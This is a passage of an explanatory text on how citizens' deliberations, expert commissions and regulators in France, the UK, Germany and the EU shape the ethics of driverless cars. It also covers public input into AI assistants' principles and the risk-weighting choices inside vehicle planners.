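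## Deliberation among informed citizens

Ng and Kasneci want organisations that deploy robots to consult the communities concerned, and CREP includes citizens' juries in one of its four steps. Both proposals rely on *deliberation*, discussion in which people receive information, hear other views and give reasons before they judge. Deliberation aims to find out what people would think after learning about the subject and listening to others whose situation differs from theirs, whereas a poll records what they think when asked.

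In the town with 900 drivers and 100 cyclists, a poll on passing distance would mostly collect answers from people who have never had a car pass close to them while cycling. In a deliberation, a few of the drivers would spend a day or two with some of the cyclists, and could ask an engineer how much longer a wider gap would make their trips.

### From invitation to recommendation

Organisers typically go through five steps:

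1. They invite people at random and fill quotas for features such as age, gender and income, so that the group resembles the population.
2. They give participants a balanced briefing on the facts and the main arguments.
3. Participants question experts who hold different views.
4. Participants talk in small groups, each with a facilitator who tries to bring in the quieter people.
5. The group agrees or votes on recommendations, and the organisers report them to whoever will make the decision.

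In a citizens' jury, a couple of dozen people or fewer deliberate together. *Citizens' Jury on Responsible Smart Mobility* (Simone, Pellizzone and Gaballo, 2023) reports on a jury of 24 residents of Lombardy who met in Milan in June 2022 and wrote recommendations on data-driven transport for the regional government. A citizens' assembly is larger and usually meets several times. A public dialogue is looser and may end with a report of people's views instead of a verdict.

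Pollsters influence the result mainly through whom they ask and how they word the question. Organisers of a deliberation have more ways to influence it. In the town, the briefing might give the average delay behind a cyclist but not the number of close passes. The expert might come from a carmaker rather than a hospital. The summary might say that "most participants" accepted a one-metre gap without mentioning that every cyclist in the room objected.

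### Debates in France and abroad

On 27 January 2018, more than 350 people in five parts of France debated driverless cars, according to Missions Publiques' *Autonomous mobility and vehicles*. Missions Publiques, a French organisation that runs citizens' debates, started the project. One of its partners was Forum Vies Mobiles (the Mobile Lives Forum), a think tank supported by the railway company SNCF. The think tank concluded from the day that driverless cars could be used to change how people travel. Its list of the other partners includes local authorities and a government ministry, as well as Airbus, the insurer Allianz and the transport operator Keolis. Companies with a stake in the result therefore helped carry out the debate, though that alone doesn't show that they biased it.

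An international series followed. Missions Publiques' *Citizens' debate on driverless vehicles* reports that nearly 700 people in Singapore, Europe and North America attended the June 2019 round. Chng, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Engaging citizens in driverless mobility*, analysed dialogues with 945 people in 15 cities. They found optimism in every city, but trust and acceptance fell as the level of automation rose. They suspect this is partly because automation is usually presented as a series of increasing levels. If so, briefing participants differently might have changed their answers.

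Missions Publiques (2019) reports that participants in the Lille dialogue, who were not asked whom a driverless vehicle should kill, wanted driverless transport to fit in with walking and cycling. They also wanted everyone to have access to the same service, including people with reduced mobility, people without a licence and people in the countryside. They thought the metropolitan authority should lead the change, and they asked for the dialogue to continue beyond a single day.

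Cerema, a French public agency for planning and transport, based a publication on the lessons of the 2018 debate. The publication helped the debate reach planners, but it isn't evidence that the debate changed any of their decisions.

### The UK's public dialogue

The UK Department for Transport held workshops on connected and automated vehicles (CAVs) in Abergavenny, Glasgow, Leeds, Millbrook and Milton Keynes between October and December 2018. Participants met for an evening, a full day and a half day. *CAV public acceptability dialogue* (McCool, 2019) reports that 158 people completed at least two of the three sessions. The organisers set quotas for age, gender, ethnicity and socio-economic group, and sought a mix of drivers and non-drivers from towns and the countryside. They described the subject to recruits only as "The future of transport", to avoid recruiting mainly people who were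 already keen on driverless cars.

In the second workshop, each participant chose the five considerations that mattered most to them from a list of 33 and used them to judge whether three imagined futures would be better or worse than today. Road safety was the most popular choice, followed by affordability. Some participants also rode in a simulator, a driverless pod or a highly automated car. A trip at ten miles an hour convinced some of them that full automation was further away than they had thought.

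Most participants were generally positive about the technology, but they wanted to know who would benefit from it. They hoped it would help disabled people travel, but asked who would help a passenger in and out of a car with no driver. They worried that companies would design for the biggest markets instead of the greatest needs. They wanted close regulation of manufacturers, and most felt that a passenger who wasn't in control should not be at fault in a crash. They expected job losses, though they saw these as part of a wider trend. They also asked who would pay for changes to the roads.

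Trolley cases came up, but the groups did not discuss them at length. One participant in Leeds asked whether a car would choose an old person or a child, and many people disliked the idea of programming cars to put some lives first. The organisers' activities steered the conversation, so what the groups discussed is not a pure measure of what people care about. Still, it suggests that trolley cases take up a larger share of the research on driverless cars than of the public's concerns.

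McCool is candid about the organisers' influence, and three details show how it worked:

- The original plan included a question about the government's role in developing and deploying the technology. The organisers gave it lower priority to make time for questions about sharing vehicles.
- Participants took it for granted that driverless cars need a constant data connection, and worried about places with a poor signal. According to McCool, the dialogue's focus on *connected* vehicles probably gave them this idea, and nobody confirmed or challenged it.
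- Participants who spoke to specialists about insurance and liability became less worried about who would be responsible for a crash. Those who had no such opportunity stayed concerned.

An oversight group checked the materials for balance. It included Ford, a motor industry association, Age UK, the road safety charity Brake and the walking and cycling charity Sustrans. Its chair headed the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, the government unit that would be the main user of the findings. That unit wanted the technology to succeed, so an independent chair would have been a better safeguard.

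### What the government did with it

The same official guaranteed in the report's foreword that participants' voices would influence how the government approached the technology. The Department for Transport's *CAV Public Acceptability Dialogue* (2019), an independent evaluation, found that their influence was fairly modest. The dialogue's findings were feeding into the unit's strategy, but the evaluators thought they were unlikely to change its goals substantively. The wording of the strategy and the plan for communicating with the public did change. The unit also used the findings to support including safety and security in its budget plans.

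One reason was that a research team in the department ran the project, while the people who would use the results worked in another unit and were less involved in choosing the questions. The evaluators finished in August 2019, so they could not have seen any effects that took longer to appear.

A minister can also choose what to take from a long report. Jack Stilgoe, an academic who helped design and run the dialogue, complains in *A public consultation on self-driving cars has raised important and challenging questions* that the transport minister George Freeman "accentuates the positive" when discussing the dialogue. Stilgoe agrees that participants were excited about the possibilities, but says this was only part of the story.

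The government continued to consult the public. The Department for Transport's *The Great Self-Driving Exploration* (2023) reports citizens' views of self-driving vehicles in future transport systems. More than 1,000 people took part, according to Autonomous Vehicle International, and self-driving vehicles spent a week each in Alnwick, Taunton and Manchester. Participants again raised concerns about unequal access, liability and the loss of human contact, according to Future Transport News' *UK new research published into public perception of self-driving vehicles*. People in Manchester saw fewer benefits for their area than people in the other two places did.

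### How an explanation doubled support

British law requires driverless cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. In a more recent exercise, the government asked members of the public what they made of that phrase. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and the villages around Acle in Norfolk. Participants watched a video, questioned an expert and sorted cards describing situations on the road. They filled in a survey before and after the workshop. The table shows whether they thought "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark for judging the cars' safety.

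| | Before (87 people) | After (84 people) |
|---|---|---|
| **Yes** | 37.9% | 72.6% |
| **Not sure** | 44.8% | 16.7% |
| **No** | 17.2% | 10.7% |

A poll would have given something like the first column, so the difference between polling and deliberating is large here. Many people had found the phrase "careful and competent" vague, and some took it to mean an average driver. The researchers then showed them a graph that put it well above average, and people accepted the benchmark only once they understood it this way. The researchers acknowledge that the graph may have raised support more than the words alone would have.

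The 72.6% figure therefore measures support for the researchers' explanation of the phrase. A regulator that later applied a lower standard under the same name could not claim that these participants had approved it. We also cannot tell how much the discussion added, because no comparison group saw the graph without taking part in the discussion.

The workshops also gathered views that a trolley survey could not. When participants described careful driving, they mentioned leaving plenty of space when passing other road users, and non-drivers in Stirling raised the problem of cars driving too close to cyclists. Asked what evidence of safety they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audits. They said they distrusted information from the manufacturers.

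The department commissioned the research to inform its safety principles. A public consultation on those principles followed and was due to close on 9 September, according to *The UK government wants your views on self-driving technology (probably)* (Burnett, 2026).

### Public input into AI assistants

An AI assistant also has moral defaults, such as which requests it refuses and how it handles political arguments, and its developer usually sets them. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tried letting members of the public write them. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe what they believe was the first language model trained on principles from such a process. The method builds on Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow a written list of principles, called a constitution.

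The participants were 1,002 US adults, chosen to be representative by age, gender, income and region. They used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, and participants had to vote on 30 before adding any. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates and statements that were offensive, irrelevant or unclear, leaving 275 statements.

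Software then sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their votes. A statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. Suppose one group has 600 people and the other 400. If 98% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one agree with a statement, 868 people support it, but its score is only 0.98 × 0.70 = 0.69. A statement that 86% of each group supports has 860 supporters and scores 0.74. The actual cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would get in, even though the first has more supporters.

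*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring makes the process less majoritarian than a simple vote, but it protects only groups that show up in the voting pattern. If ten participants were blind and differed from everyone else only on a statement about describing images, the software would not treat them as a group.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social dimensions and did equally well on language and maths. It tended to reframe contentious topics positively where the other model refused. The principles that caused these differences are hard to identify because Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely the model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated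 whether such a model follows any particular principle.

The researchers made all the choices that turned votes into rules. They set the cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's, mainly because training was more likely to work that way. They also removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because a constitution could not give the model that ability. That was reasonable for a chatbot, but an assistant that can send emails could report a crime, so the public's view would now be worth having.

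### OpenAI's version

OpenAI's Model Spec states how its models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each looked at 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

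Researchers and AI models turned these disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the guidelines on political content were among those that changed.

OpenAI lists serious limitations. Its staff chose the requests, and nobody asked participants afterwards whether the proposed changes reflected what they meant. Participants also judged each answer in isolation, so someone could favour allowing erotica without having considered the safety of children. The 80% is also less independent than it looks, because the model that interpreted the rules was trained on data about human preferences.

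The follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026), released a public dataset of the criteria that the same participants had written and rated for what a good answer should do or avoid. The full version keeps about 15,000 criteria, including some that conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion asks the model to avoid religious commentary unless the user wants it, and another asks for relevant Islamic context. A shorter version keeps at most four compatible criteria for each question and includes neither of these two. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short version often reflects "the biases of dominant perspectives" among the participants.

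Hitzig and colleagues also tested the criteria on new answers, with 685 of the original participants and 297 new people. Participants preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The criteria therefore predict what any one person wants better than guessing would, but only weakly. The researchers offer them as a tool for studying disagreement and say that they represent the participants' views, not OpenAI's. Outsiders can now check where a model departs from those views, but the company has not committed to bringing its models into line with them.

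Anthropic's and OpenAI's projects were closer to unusually open-ended surveys than to full deliberation. Anthropic's participants voted on each other's statements without discussing them, and OpenAI's gave reasons that the other participants didn't hear. OpenAI says that future work needs to give people more context and more time to deliberate.

### Is deliberation fairer than polling?

Deliberation gives people more say over which questions are asked. This helps people outside the car, whose concerns the Moral Machine mostly left out. But a poll can also ask about ordinary concerns. Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, reports a November survey in which job losses were Britons' greatest fear. Trolley surveys are narrow because of their designers' choices, not because of a defect in polling itself.

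Deliberation has the same self-selection problem as the Moral Machine, in a different form. Giving up two days is a bigger commitment than clicking through 13 dilemmas, and quotas can't correct for who is willing or free to make it. In Norfolk, organisers struggled to recruit rural non-drivers, partly because the journey to the venue in Norwich put them off. Having no car and few buses gives these people an obvious interest in driverless transport, but it also made it hard for them to attend.

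Anthropic's project excluded people more directly. Huang and colleagues screened out anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because such people had given poor data in a pilot. They assumed this would cause little bias, since 58% of Americans had used or heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But the other 42% had not. Some of them would have passed the screening later that year, but the rest could still have to deal with an employer or public office that uses an AI assistant.

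Some participants talk more than others. Small tables and good facilitators help, but readers of the report on the UK dialogue can't check how well they worked, because the organisers recorded most of the discussion without noting who said what. The 2026 workshops dealt with one imbalance by having drivers and non-drivers meet separately. In Leicester, most drivers thought that most drivers were careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers thought so. Meeting separately let the non-drivers express this view without drivers arguing back, but it also meant that the drivers didn't hear it from them.

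A citizens' jury may also be too small to include every minority. If wheelchair users are 1% of a population, a jury of 24 people chosen purely at random has a 79% chance of including none. Even a group of 158 has a 20% chance. Organisers can reserve places, but only for the groups they think of, and one or two people then have to speak for their whole group.

Small dialogues can also miss differences between demographic groups. McCool found few in the UK dialogue, but warns that it may have had too few participants to detect them. The Greater London Authority's *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026) found, for instance, that women in London were more likely than men to be concerned about road danger. A regulator who relied only on the dialogue might have concluded that everybody wants much the same thing.

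Including more people would help, but deliberation takes a lot of time and money. The 2018 dialogue involved 158 people and took roughly 300 days of their combined time, plus the time of facilitators, paid specialists and officials. An online survey can reach thousands of people with far less of both. It would be sensible to use a small deliberation to find out which questions matter and a large survey to find out how many people hold each view. The researchers behind the 2026 workshops similarly recommend testing the wording of the safety principles on a nationally representative sample.

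Even a well-run deliberation is unfair to people who are affected by its outcome but not invited. Carmakers and AI companies sell the same software in many countries. Anthropic's participants all came from the United States. OpenAI's lived in 19 countries, but about a third were in the US and all of them had to read English. The driverless-car dialogues took place in 15 cities in North America, Europe and Asia, so people in Africa and South America did not take part. Huang and colleagues argue that organisers should state which public they are consulting, to avoid treating its views as universal. A company that follows this advice would have to admit that users in Nairobi have not approved a default that 1,000 Americans approved.

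## How expert advice becomes regulation

A citizens' jury can recommend how much room a car should leave a cyclist, but carmakers are free to ignore the recommendation. Only a legislature or a regulator can require all of them to comply, and these bodies usually ask experts first. Germany, the European Union and the United Kingdom have all sought expert advice on driverless cars, and in each case only part of it has become law.

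### The German ethics commission

Germany's transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, gave the task to a commission of 14 people. They were experts in ethics, law and technology, including engineers, philosophers and theologians, according to Traffic Technology Today. The law firm Bird & Bird's *Ethics Committee of German Federal Ministry of Transport and Infrastructure publishes guidance* (2017) also mentions representatives of industry and the churches. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the commission. Its members included executives from Daimler and Volkswagen and the president of the ADAC, the country's largest motoring club. Thirteen of the 14 members were men, and none represented an organisation of pedestrians or cyclists.

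The commission's report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 rules. The summary in *Ethical guidelines for self-driving automobiles* (2017) begins with the claim that automated driving is an ethical imperative if it causes fewer accidents than human drivers do. In dangerous situations, protecting human life comes first. It must always be clear whether the human or the computer is driving. If an accident is unavoidable, the car may not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.

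That last ban comes from the ninth rule, the rest of which is harder to apply. The rule also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but under it, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Suppose a car's brakes fail in front of five pedestrians, and it can swerve and hit one other person instead. Killing the one because five lives outweigh one looks like offsetting, but a program that reduces injuries across all crashes would also swerve.

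The commission addressed this problem by considering the moment when engineers write the program, before anyone knows who the victims will be. If this emergency happened once a year in a country of six million people, and everyone was equally likely to be any of the six people in it, each person's yearly risk of dying this way would be 5 in 6 million if cars stayed on course and 1 in 6 million if they swerved. Even the person who eventually died would have had a good reason beforehand to want cars to swerve.

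The argument fails if people are not equally likely to be in each position. If the five are usually passengers in a minibus and the one is usually a cyclist, saving the larger group lowers the passengers' risk by raising the cyclists'. For such cases, the ninth rule also prohibits those who create traffic risks from sacrificing people who are not involved, but a cyclist on the same road is arguably involved. The members did not fully agree on these questions and asked for more research.

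German law explains some of their caution. In 2006 the Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the law treated the innocent passengers as mere objects. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, discuss an older example from criminal law, in which two shipwrecked sailors reach a plank that can carry only one. A sailor who pushes the other off acts illegally but goes unpunished, because the law can't demand that people sacrifice themselves. This excuse doesn't apply to a programmer, whose own life is not at risk. Paulo and colleagues argue that lawmakers who regulate in advance are also in a different position from the sailor, because if they refuse to choose, more people may die just so that the law can remain "blameless".

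### What became binding in Germany

Germany's first law on automated driving, which covered cars with a driver ready to take over, came into effect on 21 June 2017. The commission had presented its report only the day before, so its 20 rules can't have had much influence on that law. The Cabinet then adopted an action plan to implement the commission's results, and in 2021 parliament passed the act that allows driverless cars in approved areas. The table compares the commission's main rules on accidents with the 2021 act.

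| Commission, 2017 | Act on autonomous driving, 2021 |
|---|---|
| **Avoid and reduce harm** | Required |
| **Put human life before animals and property** | Required |
| **Ignore personal features** | Required when a danger to human lives is unavoidable |
| **Do not offset victims** | Not included |
| **Reducing the number of injuries may be justifiable** | General duty to reduce harm, but nothing on five lives against one |
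| **Do not sacrifice the uninvolved** | Not included |

The first three rules bind carmakers because a car must meet them to be allowed on the road. A manufacturer has to declare to the Federal Motor Transport Authority that its vehicle meets the act's technical requirements, and the authority then decides whether to issue an operating permit. A carmaker whose software ranked pedestrians by age could not truthfully make that declaration.

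Parliament thus adopted the rules the commission agreed on and left out the ones its members had struggled with. Paulo and colleagues describe the German regulation of moral dilemmas as still ambiguous. The ban on personal features is also the easiest rule to follow, since a manufacturer can comply by not building something it had little reason to build.

Ordinary traffic law, rather than any of these provisions, determines how closely a car may pass a cyclist. Since 2020, Germany has required drivers overtaking a cyclist to leave at least 1.5 metres in towns and 2 metres elsewhere. The 2021 act extended this rule to driverless cars by requiring them to obey traffic law. For most cyclists, the rule probably matters more than anything the commission wrote about unavoidable accidents.

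### The commission and the public on age

Visitors to the Moral Machine strongly preferred to spare the young, while the German commission forbade cars to consider age at all. The size of this apparent conflict between experts and the public depends on how the question is asked. Paulo and colleagues set out the figures from Bigman and Gray's surveys. The table shows the share of participants who wanted cars to save the young, or to save more lives, when they had to choose and when they could also ask for equal treatment.

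| | Forced choice | Equal treatment allowed | Equal treatment allowed, with the word "kill" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Save the young** | 96.1% | 22.2% | 38.8% |
| **Save more lives** | 99.6% | 60.0% | 81.6% |

In the second and third columns, most people agreed with the commission about age. Their view on whether the number of people harmed should count is closer to the part of the ninth rule that permits reducing injuries than to the part that forbids offsetting victims against one another. These participants were American and British, so the figures don't show what Germans think. Support for ignoring age was also lower when Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman offered specific rules instead of "equal treatment". The public may well be divided on age, but it is much less opposed to the commission than the Moral Machine results suggest.

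Paulo and colleagues point out that a majority preference, such as one for sparing the young, can become law in a constitutional democracy only if it respects fundamental rights. They also imagine a population in which the 70% who are elderly vote to save their own age group. A ban on considering age protects whichever age group would lose such a vote.

Bonnefon sees nothing wrong with trusting well-informed specialists, but finds it unfortunate that German citizens had no chance to express their preferences, "especially when the specialists disagreed". This is a fair complaint about how the commission treated the number of lives at stake, but a weaker one about age, where the members agreed and could give a constitutional reason.

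### The European Union's expert group

In 2020 a group of 14 experts advised the European Commission in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*. Bonnefon chaired the group, and most of the other members were university researchers in fields such as philosophy, law and transport. The group also included a Jaguar Land Rover employee and the consultant Nick Reed, who later co-wrote the UK Department for Transport's study of what 84 people thought of "careful and competent" driving.

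Two of the group's 20 recommendations deal with the distribution of risk. The first is to redress inequalities in vulnerability among road users. If, for example, cyclists did 5% of a city's travelling but suffered 15% of the serious injuries, they would still suffer three times their share after driverless cars had halved everyone's injuries. The group would allow cars to behave differently around cyclists, such as by slowing down more, to bring their protection closer to other people's. This doesn't conflict with the German ban, because riding a bicycle is not a personal feature like age.

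The second recommendation concerns dilemmas, in which a crash is unavoidable. The experts doubted that anyone could regulate exactly what a car does in each one. They would accept its behaviour if it resulted from how the car continuously distributes risk in ordinary driving, provided the car did so to improve safety and make it more equal between groups of road users. Engineers have since written formulas for distributing risk this way. The experts did not want manufacturers to decide alone what counts as a fair distribution, and called for inclusive deliberation with the public.

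This kind of advice has no legal force. The Commission's own research centre published another report on the subject, Van Wynsberghe and Guimarães Pereira's *Mobility Imaginaries* (2021), with the standard notice that it "does not imply a policy position of the European Commission".

Some of the ideas became binding in 2022, in the EU's regulation on the approval of fully automated vehicles. When human lives are unavoidably at risk, the car may not weigh them by personal characteristics. It may not put the safety of people inside above that of people outside, which rules out the egoistic setting of an ethical knob. Its strategy for avoiding collisions should also consider how vulnerable other road users are.

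It is hard to tell how much of this came from the expert group. The clause on personal characteristics closely resembles the German act of the year before. The clause on vulnerability is closest to the group's recommendation but requires much less, since a car can take a cyclist's vulnerability into account without reducing cyclists' share of the harm. The call for public deliberation is reflected least, since a manufacturer can get a vehicle approved under the regulation without anyone having asked the public what distribution of risk it would accept.

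### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

The Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024, after a four-year review by the law commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland. A vehicle must pass a "self-driving test" before anyone can use it on British roads without a human monitoring it. To pass, it must be designed to drive itself and be able to do so safely and legally. When judging what is safe, the transport secretary must have "particular regard" to a statement of safety principles. The secretary must also assess the whole fleet's performance every year and publish the conclusions.

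Parliament set two aims for the statement. Driverless cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and should make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. The law commissions had consulted the public on three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and anything safer than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed about how much safer, so the commissions left the choice to ministers. When the government proposed the careful and competent driver as the standard, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against.

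The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft statement, explains that this standard is higher than that of the average driver because the average includes people who are distracted or drunk. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence still thought it too low, because it seemed to accept the current number of deaths. The department decided against a stricter standard, arguing that nobody had defined one that regulators could measure, that it could delay the cars and their benefits, and that a planned United Nations regulation uses the same benchmark. As of June 2026, the department expected that regulation to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopted it.

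The draft contains ten principles, mostly about behaviour such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and driving predictably. The department says participants in its public workshops also described good driving in terms of behaviour rather than statistics. Some drivers in Leicester wanted to add "considerate" to "careful and competent". The seventh principle now includes being considerate around pedestrians, cyclists, children, older adults and disabled people. That might reflect the workshops, but British law already had an offence of driving without reasonable consideration for others.

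### Does the draft protect every group?

The sixth principle covers fairness between road users. Cars should improve road safety "for all" and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This helps people outside the car, because a company could not defend a large rise in cyclists' injuries by pointing to a larger fall in passengers'. But the wording is weaker than the department's explanation that overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group. The draft apparently allows a group's risk to increase as long as the increase is not "disproportionate", a word it doesn't define.

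The sixth principle also deals with increases in risk, not how people share safety gains. Under Awad and colleagues' Program B, passenger deaths fall from 80 to 1 and cyclist deaths from 20 to 19. No group's risk goes up, so Program B seems to satisfy the principle. A transport secretary who thought the program unfair would have to rely on the vaguer seventh principle, which is about interacting safely with people at greater risk.

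In June 2026 the department summarised the responses to its call for evidence in a second document, *Automated vehicles* (2026). Of the 59 who answered the question, 85% wanted a principle on equality and fairness. Many said the cars should make every group of road users safer, and several wanted incident data broken down by type of road user so that the public could check. Opponents argued that fairness had nothing to do with road safety, or that the United Nations regulation already covered it.

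The department received only 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations. These included 11 safety and road user groups, nine insurers, seven trade bodies and seven developers or manufacturers. The department counted no responses from academia and none from disability groups, even though it was developing a principle that names disabled people. Academics may have responded as individuals or through the ten research, consultancy and professional organisations, and disabled people may belong to the road user groups. The department had also heard from members of the public in its workshops.

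The consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026 (CMS, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). The industry body ITS UK supported the draft but asked for clear definitions and objective metrics (*Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles*, 2026). In November, MPs debated the safety of automated vehicles (Salisbury, *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*, 2026). The government had apparently not published a final statement by early December. It expects the full regulatory framework to be ready by late 2027, according to a summary of a June letter (Beyond the Vote, 2026).

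Local licensing authorities also have some power, because a taxi-like driverless service needs their consent. In London, that authority is Transport for London. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) considers what criteria should govern consent, including road danger, accessibility and congestion. A city could therefore set requirements beyond the national principles, at least for robotaxis.

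### What the people who build the cars think

These rules leave many decisions to the people who design, deploy and approve the cars. For *All things equal* (2025), Milford, Malgir and colleagues interviewed 46 of them, mostly in Switzerland and other Western countries. Thirty-three had worked directly on driverless cars, ten came from related fields such as traffic management, and three were regulators.

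The interviewers told each expert two stories. In the first, a car comes round a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. In the second, a boulder falls onto the road, and the car must either hit the boulder, killing the car's occupant, or swerve onto the pavement, killing a pedestrian. The interviewers then tried to change the expert's mind by altering the story, for example by adding people, making one of them a child or putting a pedestrian on the wrong side of the road.

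Thirteen experts kept their original opinion in both stories, eight changed it in both, and eight changed it in one. Eleven wavered without committing themselves. The remaining six avoided the question, one by saying that the car would have more than two options.

The experts' most common reason for changing or keeping an opinion was the number of people at risk. Seventeen mentioned saving more lives, though not always on principle. One argued that it is safer to give a group more room because its movements are harder to predict than a single person's. Ten experts appealed to the rules of the road. One of them said the car had to stay off the pavement even if several passengers died, because the pedestrian "has nothing to do with it".

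Eight experts said the car should not swerve in any version of the boulder scenario. They reasoned that the occupant had chosen to travel by driverless car and the pedestrian had not. One applied this even to children in the car, because their parents had accepted the risk for them. Three other experts would always protect the occupant. One of the three had heard from several companies that the people inside the vehicle had to survive.

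Five experts cared about what kind of people the victims were, and one wanted to know how valuable each was to society. The German act and the EU regulation forbid a car to use such information, so some experts on the technology would start from a principle that is illegal in much of Europe.

The interviewers changed the stories differently for each expert, so the counts don't show which reason is strongest. Milford and colleagues also overstate the difference between the German commission and the experts who favoured saving more lives. They describe the two as directly opposed, but the commission's ninth rule allows general programming to reduce injuries. Their finding that the experts agreed on very little is more secure, and it means a regulator who asked three of them for "the expert view" could easily get three different answers.

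### Why the experts hold humans responsible

In *'That's just weird'* (Milford, Elger and Shaw, 2025), the same 46 experts discuss whether a car that kills someone has really made a decision. Sixteen thought the decision came from outside the car, mostly from its designers but also from its training data. One compared the car to a lion, which can kill a person but has no moral rules. Another said a human must have been in charge at some point, though "not necessarily in the last milliseconds". This expert would accept a human approving either the individual action or the rule behind it. In a crash, only approving the rule is practical, which is a good reason to examine moral defaults before the cars are on the road.

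Six experts worried that nobody could trace why a car had acted as it did, which would make it harder to justify holding programmers responsible. If a neural network learned from millions of examples to pass cyclists closely, no programmer may ever have chosen the distance. One expert asked whether the decision would belong to the person who wrote the code or to an ethics committee.

The law can assign responsibility without establishing who caused a vehicle's behaviour. The draft British statement makes a regulated body responsible for ensuring that an authorised vehicle keeps to the principles. If the vehicle makes close passes, that body must correct them, and the regulator doesn't have to find the engineer who caused them. German law also requires a human technical supervisor who can switch the vehicle off, but a supervisor can do little about a crash that takes a second.

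Some experts preferred to leave such decisions to machines, but a few of them wanted this only if people could see how the machines decided. Several argued that a human in an emergency acts on reflex, while a car could take in more data and decide faster, though some of them doubted that cars could do this yet. Others disliked the idea of every car doing the same thing. One expert saw an advantage in uniformity and gave the example of speeding near a school. Retraining all the drivers in the area would take 40 years, the expert said, but a company could update all its cars by the next day.

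### What regulators can do, and what they can miss

A researcher can show that cars pass cyclists too closely, but a regulator can require the company to change the software and withdraw its permission to operate if it refuses. A regulator can also impose the same rule on every company, so that none loses customers by protecting people outside the car. Outside researchers often have to work with whatever a company publishes, while a regulator can demand data the company would rather keep private. The British act includes powers to require information and punish failures.

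Participants in the British workshops wanted the government to use this kind of power. They thought the government, not the industry, should set safety benchmarks, and were reluctant to let developers assess their own performance. One driver in Leicester expected companies to make the cars excellent at first, to get people hooked, and then let standards slip.

If a regulator consults only a few experts, its rules can spread their oversights to every car in the country. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers may all miss a problem that a blind pedestrian would mention immediately. The small number of specialists makes this worse. Bonnefon, Reed and Lütge, for example, have each sat on an official expert group and also written research on the same subject. All three were well qualified, but a government that consults such people one after another is not getting fully independent opinions.

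Governments could address this by consulting a wider range of people, since more experts of the same kind would not fix it. The German commission included two carmakers and a motoring club, and could also have included a cycling organisation and a disability group. The British government could still ask disability organisations directly, and pay them for their time, before it decides what counts as a "disproportionate" increase in risk.

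## How engineers distribute risk among road users

A regulator can tell a carmaker not to increase cyclists' risk disproportionately, but the car needs an instruction it can carry out several times a second. The software that carries it out is the *planner*, which decides where the car goes next. A planner generates many possible paths for the next few seconds and estimates, for each one, how likely each person nearby is to be harmed, and how badly. It combines these estimates into a score for each path, picks the path with the lowest score, and repeats the process a moment later with new sensor data.

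When driving is treated as risk management, designers have to decide how much risk each person should bear on every trip, including the vast majority that end safely. They don't have to decide who should die in an unavoidable crash, as they would in a trolley case.

### Where the moral weight enters

Engineers usually define *risk* as the probability of harm multiplied by its severity. Suppose a car's planner is comparing two paths for passing between a truck and a cyclist. In this invented example, severity runs from 0 (no injury) to 1 (the worst injury), and the probabilities are chances per million passes.

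| | Path near the truck | Path near the cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| **Passenger's risk** | 2.0 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 |
| **Cyclist's risk** | 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 |
| **Total, equal weights** | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| **Total, cyclist's risk counted twice** | 2.6 | 2.7 |

If everyone's risk counts equally, the car takes the path near the cyclist because that path has the lower total risk. If the cyclist's risk counts double, the car moves towards the truck instead. The car switches paths when the weight on the cyclist's risk reaches 1.75. The road, the sensors and the physics are the same either way, so the weight is a moral choice, and leaving it out is the same as setting it to 1.

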